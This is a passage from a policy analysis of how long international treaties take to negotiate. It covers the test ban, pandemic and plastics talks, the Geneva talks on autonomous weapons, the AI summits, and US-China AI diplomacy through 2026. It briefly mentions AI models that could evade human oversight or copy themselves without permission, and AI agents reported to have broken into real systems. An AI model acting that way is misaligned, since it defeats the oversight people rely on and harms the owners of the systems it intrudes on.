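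The test-ban talks went much faster. On 19 November 1993 the UN General Assembly unanimously asked the Conference to negotiate a ban on all nuclear test explosions, and delegates began work the following January. China and France strained the talks by insisting on carrying out more tests first. According to *30 years later* (2026), a history by IPPNW, an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, the main complaints about the final draft were that it allowed computer simulations and some laboratory experiments, so nuclear states could keep improving their weapons, and that it did not directly commit them to disarm. India refused to accept the draft, and the Conference ended its negotiations in August 1996 without agreement.

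Australia then took the text to the General Assembly, as the superpowers had done with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. That was 2.8 years after the mandate, about as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol took.

The vote got around India's veto over adoption, but the text gave India another, because the treaty takes effect only once 44 named states, including India, have ratified it. The chemical weapons treaty needed ratification by any 65 states. When Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the test ban, in July 2026, nine of the 44 had still not done so, according to *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), a release from CTBTO, the organisation that will verify the ban. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States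 have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The treaty has had some effect anyway. Its organisation runs 307 of a planned 337 monitoring facilities, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested since it opened for signature. But the United States had stopped testing in 1992, before the negotiating mandate, so the treaty does not explain all of the restraint. That restraint is also less secure than it was, because the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

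### Plastics and pandemics

Governments launched talks on pandemics in December 2021 and on plastic pollution in March 2022. Both sets of negotiators missed their 2024 deadlines, but only the pandemic negotiators have adopted a text since.

The plastics talks had a two-year timeline (CNA, *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March*, 2026). The UN resolution that began them asked for a treaty covering the full life cycle of plastics, and governments still disagree about whether that includes limits on production. About 100 countries want to address the growth in production. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit and prefer to focus on waste, while the European Union says it cannot accept a treaty that deals only with waste. At a 2023 session in Paris, delegates argued for about two days over whether they could ever take a vote, and did not settle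 the question.

Sessions in Busan, South Korea, and then in Geneva ended without agreement, and the committee has since changed its chair, according to Jendrischik (2026), in *Plastikabkommen*. The new chair, Julio Cordano, has written a guide for delegates with options for each article. One option would exclude plastic production from the treaty. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*, an Associated Press report of 5 December 2026, quotes environmental groups who consider the guide a gift to the industry, and a former negotiator for Panama who fears that it "takes us further from a treaty". Cordano thinks the differences can be resolved. The talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027, and a deal there would come five years after the mandate.

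Negotiators at the World Health Organization (WHO) missed their May 2024 deadline for a pandemic treaty, and governments gave them up to another year. The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, about three and a half years after talks began. The United States, which was leaving the organisation, took no part in the final talks.

Negotiators completed the WHO Pandemic Agreement by leaving the most difficult subject to an annex that they had not yet written. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return they would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and medicines that companies develop from them. Many developing countries had waited a long time for COVID-19 vaccines and did not want to promise samples without a firm promise in return.

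States cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until they have adopted its annex, so adopting the agreement had less legal effect than adopting the other treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, could take effect before states had settled the details of inspections. Governments planned to finish the pandemic annex by May 2026 but missed that date too. On 13 November they said they hoped to have it ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

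Late in 2026, negotiators were still working on basic provisions. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a September session on which pathogens the annex should cover, what a country must do when it detects one, and which laboratories and databases should take part. Delegates reached no consensus, though several said their positions were converging and they saw no reason to rush. After two more weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both pathogen access and benefit sharing, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). If governments keep to the new date, the agreement could open for signature about five and a half years after negotiations were launched, and it would then need 60 ratifications to enter into force.

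### The view from the third year

The table shows roughly what an outsider could have known about each negotiation in the third year after its mandate. It leaves out the landmine treaty, which its sponsors finished in about one year.

| Negotiation | Third year | State of the talks | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1986–87 | Bracketed text, dispute over inspections | Adopted 1992, in force 1997 |
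| Biological weapons protocol | 1996–97 | Bracketed text, dispute over inspections | Collapsed 2001 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1967–68 | Text finished and adopted | In force 1970 |
| Montreal Protocol | 1987–88 | Text finished and adopted | In force 1989 |
| Test-ban treaty | 1995–96 | Text finished and adopted | Not in force |
| Pandemic Agreement | 2023–24 | Deadline missed | Adopted 2025, not open for signature |
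| Plastics treaty | 2024–25 | Deadline missed | No text agreed |
| Fissile material treaty | 1997–98 | No negotiating committee | No treaty |

The fissile material talks are the easiest failure to identify. A mandate that has not led to a committee after two years is a bad sign, and none of the successful treaties had that problem.

The test ban treaty won a large majority of votes, but its article on entry into force required ratification by a state that had just rejected the text, so it was foreseeable that the treaty might stall. The number of objectors was a poor guide to whether a treaty would take effect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect without France and China because its text didn't require them to join.

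It would have been much harder to predict which of the chemical and biological weapons inspection talks would succeed. In both, delegates in Geneva were working by consensus on a long draft full of brackets, and a major power had not accepted the inspections that others wanted. The biological talks arguably looked more promising, since the Cold War was over and the chemical weapons treaty offered a model. Nothing in the drafts showed that the Soviet Union would accept mandatory chemical weapons inspections in 1987, or that the United States would reject the biological protocol in 2001.

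The missed deadlines of 2024 also gave no indication of which talks would succeed. With hindsight, the pandemic negotiators had the easier problem, because they could agree on the rest of the treaty and leave its central bargain to an annex written later. Postponing limits on plastic production would leave a treaty mainly about waste, which one side wants and the other has refused. An observer in 2024 might have noticed this difference, but would also have had to guess that governments would accept a pandemic treaty before the annex was written.

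The attitude of the most important governments is probably the best remaining clue to whether talks will succeed, though it can change within a few years. In 1997 the United States had no position on biological inspections, which was a reason for doubt. By the end of 1998 its president had publicly endorsed them and its diplomats wanted to finish the talks within about a year. An observer who had waited until then for a clearer answer would have become more confident in the protocol.

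## Talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, 2013 to 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing to negotiate a treaty on them. An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A ban on some or all of these weapons would be an AI red line, and diplomats have discussed it for longer than any other proposed AI prohibition.

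### From informal meetings to a shared text

In November 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decided to hold an informal meeting on autonomous weapons. The CCW is a framework treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The meeting took place in May 2014, and two more followed, in 2015 and 2016. In December 2016 the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them, which first met in November 2017.

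In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile asked for a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. This is the clearest candidate for a first formal proposal, but the members could not agree on it. In November 2019 they instead endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles, which affirm that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles do not prohibit any weapon. A review conference in December 2021 also ended without a negotiating mandate.

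In July 2023 Guterres called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war, and regulate other autonomous weapons. His deadline was more realistic than it now looks, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Montreal Protocol and the test-ban treaty each took less than three years from mandate to adoption. A mandate in 2023 could have produced a treaty in time.

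The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject that December, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, and another a year later, by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions. In 2025, 156 states backed a third resolution in committee. It urged the CCW's members to finish their preparatory work "with a view to future negotiation", according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025). None of these resolutions opened negotiations. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* points out that the 2025 one created no new process and left the work in Geneva.

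The CCW's members had meanwhile given the group of experts a firmer task. From 2023 it was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be (UNODA, 2025). The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a rolling text. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, describes a draft divided into "boxes", each on a different element of a possible agreement. At the September 2025 session delegates were still debating the first box and what counts as a weapon's critical functions, but 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text.

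In early September 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, described the agreed text as a definition of the weapons and a first step towards treaty talks. The experts had completed their task almost three years after receiving it, but the text was not binding.

The experts also had little time. In 2026 the group had two sessions of five days each. It has met for five to ten days in most years, which probably adds up to only about 100 days since 2014. The forum that negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention usually met for about six months a year. The CCW's annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

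### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group's mandate ran out in 2026, so the CCW's members had to decide at their review conference in November what would follow it. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the 128 members, just over half, as ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Midway through the conference, the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

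The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026), and Russia blocked the agenda. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the following days. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of his information came from delegates in the corridors. But his account of the changes to the proposed mandate is specific, and the outcome he describes matches other reports.

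| Time | Task under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts |
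| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate an instrument |

Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By two in the morning, the treaty's supporters had given up the commitment to a binding result, but Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. The United States had opposed a treaty mandate too, but Stanciuc's *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026) also names Russia as the country that blocked formal negotiations.

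The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They committed to hold more expert meetings in 2027 and 2028 and to work on a draft, but they did not promise to finish it, to prohibit anything or to make the result binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the experts will draft the provisions and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, after which the members will decide.

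A mandate to "elaborate" a text can lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which it adopted five years later. Unlike the CCW group, however, that committee knew it was writing a convention. The new CCW mandate falls short of a negotiating mandate, although it goes a little further than the 2023 one, which asked only for elements. If every member were willing, they could adopt the finished draft as a protocol without a separate decision to negotiate.

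Reactions depended on whether people compared the result with earlier mandates or with the proposal for a treaty. The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, thought it a significant achievement but conceded that it could be viewed less favourably. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and Stop Killer Robots called the outcome watered down. Brazil had co-sponsored the failed proposal, and its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy and that "diplomats are very slow" (Associated Press, on ABC News).

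### Why Russia and the United States object

Russia argues that the existing laws of war already govern autonomous weapons. It also says that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and should stay in a forum that works by consensus. The United States prefers voluntary norms, and its diplomats proposed a non-binding code of conduct in Geneva in 2021, before the present administration took office. Just Security reports that the Trump administration regards UN decisions about the future of AI as a gross violation of national sovereignty, and that it stayed away from UN discussions of military AI in June 2026.

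The argument that existing law is enough has some force. Armies must already distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm, so a weapon that cannot meet those rules is illegal whether or not a machine chooses the target. Most governments at the conference replied that the people who wrote the rules did not have automated targeting in mind. States can disagree about how much human control the rules require, and a treaty could settle that. The argument is a better reason for a short treaty than for refusing to negotiate one, and by Friday the draft mandate was already mostly about restating existing law.

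Military advantage probably explains more of the resistance. Both countries are developing these weapons, and Russia is fighting a war in which drones are central. Campaigners make this point most often, but Russia comes close to conceding it by demanding a balance with defence interests.

China's position is less clear. It publicly supports a binding instrument, but Just Security expects China to be cautious about limits on its current military advantages. It has had little need to oppose a treaty openly while Russia and the United States do so.

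### How the consensus rule produces delay

Under the CCW's consensus rule, any of the 128 members can block a treaty or the steps that lead to one, including the agenda, the admission of observers, the experts' mandate and the wording of their report. In March 2022, for example, Russia held up the agenda at an expert session, so delegates had to talk informally.

The rule also weakens the majority's position in bargaining. Without a new decision in November 2026, the expert group would have ended. The treaty's supporters wanted to keep it, so a weak mandate was better for them than none, while Russia could accept either result. Each concession on Friday night kept the talks going but made the group's task less definite, and the final mandate leaves every member with a veto over the draft and its legal status. A state that wants no treaty gives up almost nothing by accepting more talks, and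 would probably be blamed less for that than for ending them.

The CCW's members have sometimes reached agreement under the consensus rule. They banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely. In December 2002 they agreed to negotiate a protocol on unexploded munitions left behind after wars, and they adopted it eleven months later. Russia and the United States had to consent to both protocols, and neither saw them as a serious military sacrifice. The consensus rule causes long delays when a powerful member expects to lose something important.

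Supporters of a treaty could take the subject to the General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. That is one reason many military powers want to keep the talks in the CCW. A group of willing states could also negotiate alone, as Canada and its partners did after the CCW's weak revision of its landmine rules in 1996. Le Poidevin, a Reuters correspondent, reported that In den Bosch warned in March 2026 that some countries might try this if the review conference failed. Løvold now recommends moving the talks out of the CCW.

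The diplomatic calendar made an early move to the General Assembly awkward. Its disarmament committee meets in October, a month before the review conference, so in 2026 governments had to either wait or start a rival process before they knew the result in Geneva. By the committee's next regular session, in October 2027, the experts will have started on their new mandate, and some governments will want to let them finish.

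Russia and the United States would almost certainly stay out of a treaty negotiated outside the CCW. The recent withdrawals from the landmine treaty have also made governments near Russia wary of bans that Russia does not observe. The majority has stayed in the CCW partly because it still hopes to bind the countries most likely to build the weapons.

### Thirteen years or three

If these talks count as AI diplomacy, then AI diplomacy began in November 2013, a decade before the Bletchley summit, and had been going on for thirteen years by November 2026. There are good reasons to count them. The proposed ban on autonomous weapons fits the definition of an AI red line, and it would need the agreement of the same governments as other AI treaties would. Two of those governments have objected to binding rules throughout the talks.

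The Geneva talks are a poorer guide to how long diplomacy on the most advanced AI models has been under way. Some autonomous weapons need only simple software, and the delegates in Geneva are arms control specialists who were never asked to consider systems that copy themselves or escape human control. States that open talks on those dangers will be able to reuse little of the rolling text. A reasonable compromise is to count diplomacy on AI weapons as thirteen years old and diplomacy on advanced AI in general as three, and to treat the weapons talks as evidence of what could happen to the newer ones.

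The autonomous weapons talks have gone thirteen years without a negotiating mandate, which is slow but has happened before. About seven years passed between Ireland's first draft resolution and a mandate to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty. More than eight have passed since Austria, Brazil and Chile made their proposal on autonomous weapons. Chemical weapons were on the Geneva agenda for about sixteen years before a committee received a mandate to negotiate, and a treaty followed eight years later. That case allows some optimism, but the chemical weapons talks sped up after the Soviet Union changed its position on inspections, and neither Russia nor the United States has made a comparable move on autonomous weapons.

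The Geneva talks also show that counting meetings and documents is a poor way to measure progress towards a treaty. Between 2014 and 2026, the CCW's members met regularly, endorsed principles, and agreed on a definition, but never adopted a mandate to negotiate.

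## Diplomacy on advanced AI from Bletchley to the end of 2026

Between November 2023 and the end of 2026, governments held four large AI summits and opened a UN forum on AI, and the United States and China agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. None of these steps created legal obligations. The only binding AI treaty of the period came from the Council of Europe, which had begun preparing it in 2019.

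### Bletchley and Seoul

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised to study the risks together, develop policies at home and meet again. They accepted that those policies might differ between countries, and set no limits on what anyone could build.

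The summit also led to an ongoing scientific review of the risks. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it, with an international advisory panel formed after the summit, according to *International AI Safety Report published*, a note by the law firm Wiggin. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that over 100 experts wrote the 2026 edition and more than 30 countries nominated advisers. Shared scientific findings helped the ozone negotiators in April 1987, but by then governments had a mandate and a draft treaty to apply them to.

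The second summit took place in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their examples included models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight or copy themselves without permission. They wanted to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement.

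Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, made separate promises in Seoul. Each said it would define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

This is the closest the summits have come to AI red lines. A rule against building a system above a certain level of danger is in substance a red line, although here the companies chose the level and nobody could hold them to it. The ministers in Seoul also set a date for returning to the subject, as governments had done for CFCs in Vienna in 1985, but unlike the Vienna conference, they did not give a mandate to negotiate.

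### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's ministers adopted its Framework Convention on AI on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. In September 2019, its ministers had set up a committee to study whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. A second committee, set up to write the framework, first met in April 2022. Several countries from outside Europe took part, including the United States, Canada and Japan. The negotiators finished the text in March 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

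Adoption came 4.7 years after preparatory work began and 2.1 years after the first negotiating session. The second interval is slightly shorter than the time the Montreal Protocol and the Non-Proliferation Treaty each took from mandate to adoption.

The United States, Britain, Israel, the EU and six smaller European countries signed the convention on the first day. More states signed during the first year, but no signatory ratified it. A high threshold can't explain the slow start, because the convention needs only five ratifications to take effect, three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The chemical weapons treaty needed 65 and the landmine treaty 40.

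Governments that join the convention must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public bodies use AI. They must assess the risks of AI systems, make sure that people can learn enough about a decision to challenge it, and provide remedies when a system violates someone's rights. Each government can choose whether to apply these duties directly to private companies or deal with the risks from companies in some other way.

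The convention does not require its members to prohibit any particular use of AI, so it is not a red-lines treaty. Each member must consider whether to ban or suspend uses that it regards as incompatible with human rights or democracy, and two members could reach opposite conclusions about the same system and both comply.

The exemptions also cover many of the dangers that people want red lines to prevent. The convention does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts most research on systems not yet in use, so it would not stop a laboratory from building a dangerous model that it had not released.

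A group of states including the United States negotiated the convention, a binding AI treaty, in about two years. They avoided the hardest disputes by allowing exemptions and national discretion, so agreeing on prohibitions might take longer. The United States is also much less willing to join a binding AI treaty in 2026 than it was during the negotiations.

### Paris and Delhi

At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. It contained none of the thresholds ministers had planned in Seoul. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for different reasons. US Vice-President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address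 national security.

Leicht argues that Britain's plan for regular safety summits failed because too many other governments started to care about AI. They had their own priorities rather than Britain's focus on dangerous models, and France then dropped that focus altogether. This seems a fair account of how the agenda changed, and France did rename the event the AI Action Summit. It would also explain why growing government interest did not produce more agreement on what to prohibit.

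India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and this time the United States, Britain and China were all among them. The declaration is voluntary and mostly concerns access to AI, skills and economic growth. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could probably sign because the declaration required so little of it, and its signature is therefore weak evidence of support for international rules.

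Many more governments took part in the later summits, but those summits dealt less with catastrophic risks. Switzerland plans to host the next one in 2027.

### The Global Call and its deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, published in September 2025 between the Paris and Delhi summits, asked for "clear and verifiable" prohibitions with strong enforcement that would apply to every company developing advanced AI. This was almost the opposite of what the two summits produced. The signatories suggested building on existing international frameworks and on companies' earlier promises, such as those made in Seoul.

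The organisers left the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats, but gave examples of two kinds. Some concern how people use AI, and could forbid anyone to use it to impersonate a human being without disclosing it. Others concern what a system itself can do, such as launching cyberattacks on critical infrastructure after an uncontrolled release. A ban on uses can apply to systems that exist now, but to ban behaviours, states would need to agree on tests to find out what a model can do before it does it.

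The campaign's signatories included people who might have been expected to resist it, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton; and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao.

The organisers argue that red lines are feasible as a minimum standard because even rival governments want to avoid a disaster that would cross their borders. Their best evidence is that the United States and China had already agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and that UNESCO's members had agreed to oppose AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Neither agreement is binding, so they show that governments can agree on what a red line should forbid, but not that they would accept a legal obligation or let anyone check their compliance.

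Kratsios gave the American answer at a Security Council debate on AI that same week, rejecting attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over the technology. By early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, the General Assembly had not invited states to negotiate red lines, and no group of willing states had begun to negotiate them. Governments had therefore reached neither the working agreement the campaign had asked for nor its fallback goal.

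The recent appeals from 21 countries, EU ministers and UN Secretary-General Guterres show that more governments want controls than a year earlier. Guterres's request would in effect move the target to late 2027, but it is not a mandate.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The United Nations is the only body that has brought every government into talks on advanced AI. In September 2024 its members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement in which they promised to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly set the terms for both in resolution 79/325.

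The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has 40 members, who serve for three years. It produces an annual report and shorter papers on particular subjects, and deals only with non-military AI, according to the Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory*. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's role as documenting where scientists agree and disagree, without prescribing policy. The United States objected even to this limited role, and in February 2026 it voted against appointing the members, joined only by Paraguay, while 117 states voted in favour.

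All 193 UN members were invited to the first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. The Dialogue is by design a non-negotiating forum, and each annual session ends with a summary by its co-chairs, so delegates never have to agree on a text. This makes it easy for governments to attend, but means that a decision to negotiate would have to come from elsewhere, most likely the General Assembly.

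The panel might still help negotiators later, as UNEP's early work on ozone research did. But UNEP's members decided within four years to draft a convention as well, and the UN's members have not decided to draft one on AI.

### Trump and Xi in 2026

The United States has been more willing to talk to China alone. Biden administration officials held one round of AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed. In May 2026 Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from Tsinghua University's research centre CISS. The first talks under the Trump administration were due in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US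 and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

In early September, after several heads of AI companies had called for stricter rules on the most advanced systems, Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" that would help China. Chinese state-backed media called the warnings fearmongering that would help the United States. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article republished by ChinaTechNews, describes both reactions and quotes the two governments' announcements after Xi's state visit to Washington later that month.

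The United States and China agreed to continue a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Their economic officials had discussed early warnings in New York just before the visit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

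In a speech on 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The report also says that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A week after the speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

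Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026)). The next day Bessent announced they had also reached an understanding about military AI.

Bessent described this understanding in two ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and then that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. The second version is much narrower, because it would allow a drone to choose and attack a single target by itself. Even for a major operation, a commander who approved a machine's list of targets would arguably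 be "involved".

The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention any such agreement. It reports only that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control. That is compatible with Bessent's account, and the leaders may well have agreed in conversation. But more than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

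On the day the presidents met in Shenzhen, delegates in Geneva were arguing over whether to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. The United States opposed a mandate to negotiate one. It evidently accepted the principle that humans should take part in military decisions, as long as other countries could not make it a legal duty.

China takes part in many more international AI initiatives than the United States. It endorsed the Paris and Delhi statements, and in July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, according to Asia Times. It is also building up a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the organization as part of a busy summer of rival meetings. These projects mostly involve sharing AI and its benefits. They make China look more cooperative,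 but they don't show whether it would accept inspections of its laboratories.

### Towards a mandate or away from one

The table's last column compares each step with the position before it. "Towards" means governments did something that would make a mandate to negotiate red lines easier to reach.

| Step | Who agreed | Main result | Binding? | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Shared warning, more meetings | No | Towards |
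| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Plan to define severe risks | No | Towards |
| Council of Europe, May 2024 | Its member states | General duties, no listed bans | Once in force, on states that ratify | Little change |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the US and Britain | Statement on inclusive AI | No | Away |
| Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Statement on access and growth | No | Little change |
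| UN Dialogue, July 2026 | Open to all UN members | Annual discussion, no negotiations | No | Little change |
| US–China talks, September to November 2026 | The United States and China | Incident channel, informal understanding | No | Slightly towards |

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers planned to define dangers that nobody should create, which would have been a natural first step towards a list of red lines. By the Paris summit nine months later, they had dropped the plan, and no later summit has taken it up. The American election explains only part of this, because France had changed the subject of the Paris summit before Trump returned to office.

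The talks between Trump and Xi are slight evidence to the contrary. They produced less on paper than the Seoul summit, but they involve the two governments whose agreement matters most, and China did not sign at Seoul. An incident channel, though not itself a step in making a treaty, could give officials some practice in describing dangerous AI behaviour to each other. Any treaty on red lines would need to define that behaviour.

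People who see these years as groundwork can point to the number of governments involved. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from Oxford, argues that the Paris and Delhi summits showed growing international engagement, and it counts the UN Dialogue among the significant changes. Far more countries do now take part. But Bengio and Robert Trager, who co-wrote the briefing, also signed the Global Call, so they presumably did not think engagement alone was enough.

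AI100, a Stanford University project that reviews the state of AI every five years, is much more critical. In a report published on 10 November 2026, it concluded that international talks on AI safety had brought no progress, according to a summary by the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса*, 2026). AI100 objected that declarations had no legal force, that attention had shifted from safety to economic gains, and that the United States and China both treated AI as a race they had to win. Its conclusion is too harsh if it covers the scientific reviews and the incident channel, but about right for progress towards binding rules since Seoul.

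Leicht goes further and thinks preventive agreements were never likely. In his view, smaller countries cannot push the great powers into a treaty, because they know less about AI, have little to offer, and would look as if they were trying to slow the leaders down to catch up. He expects governments to act only after AI has caused visible trouble, through narrow deals that heads of government strike in a hurry. His model is the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one danger from one country and still did not last. He therefore advises researchers to prepare short, separate proposals that leaders could adopt in a crisis, and to spend less effort designing permanent institutions.

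Events in autumn 2026 fit that forecast fairly well. The only new commitments by the two leading powers came from their presidents, covered narrow subjects, and followed several widely reported incidents in which AI agents broke into real systems. But the commitments came without a catastrophe, which is somewhat better than Leicht's argument implies.

Leicht notes that governments' priorities shift as they learn more about AI, but new information can also make a government more willing to negotiate. Within a few weeks, Trump went from calling the fears a conspiracy to agreeing on an incident channel. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A joint written version of the Shenzhen understanding would be a modest sign that the change is lasting.

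## What larger samples say about how long treaties take, and why

A dozen treaties and stalled talks are too few to give a reliable base rate, and people who write about arms control tend to pick the famous ones. Some researchers have timed much larger groups of agreements, most of them obscure. They report surprisingly short averages, mostly two to four years, but nearly all of these averages leave out talks that failed.

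### How long finished agreements took

Political scientists started collecting data on treaty negotiations quite late. In *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, Gilligan and Simonelli (2006) complained that their field knew very little about what happened during treaty talks, and introduced a database of 170 agreements on several subjects. It records how long each negotiation lasted, who made the first proposal and how many states took part. In *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, Simonelli (2011) analysed 168 agreements, measuring each negotiation from the first written proposal to signature.

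Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, reused Simonelli's data in 2023. He gives a mean of 2.9 years for multilateral agreements since 1945, and 3.2 years for those that concerned security and began with a proposal from a great power.

Most of the well-known prohibitions took longer than average by the same count, from about four years for the Montreal Protocol to about twenty for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and only the landmine treaty took less time. Prohibitions are probably slower because most multilateral agreements require much less of governments than giving up a weapon or closing down an industry. The average is therefore likely to underestimate how long AI red lines would take.

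Simonelli also found that when an international organisation rather than a state made the first proposal, talks lasted longer for security agreements but were shorter on other subjects. It's not clear that the organisations caused the delay in security talks, since they may take up security problems that no government has been willing to lead on.

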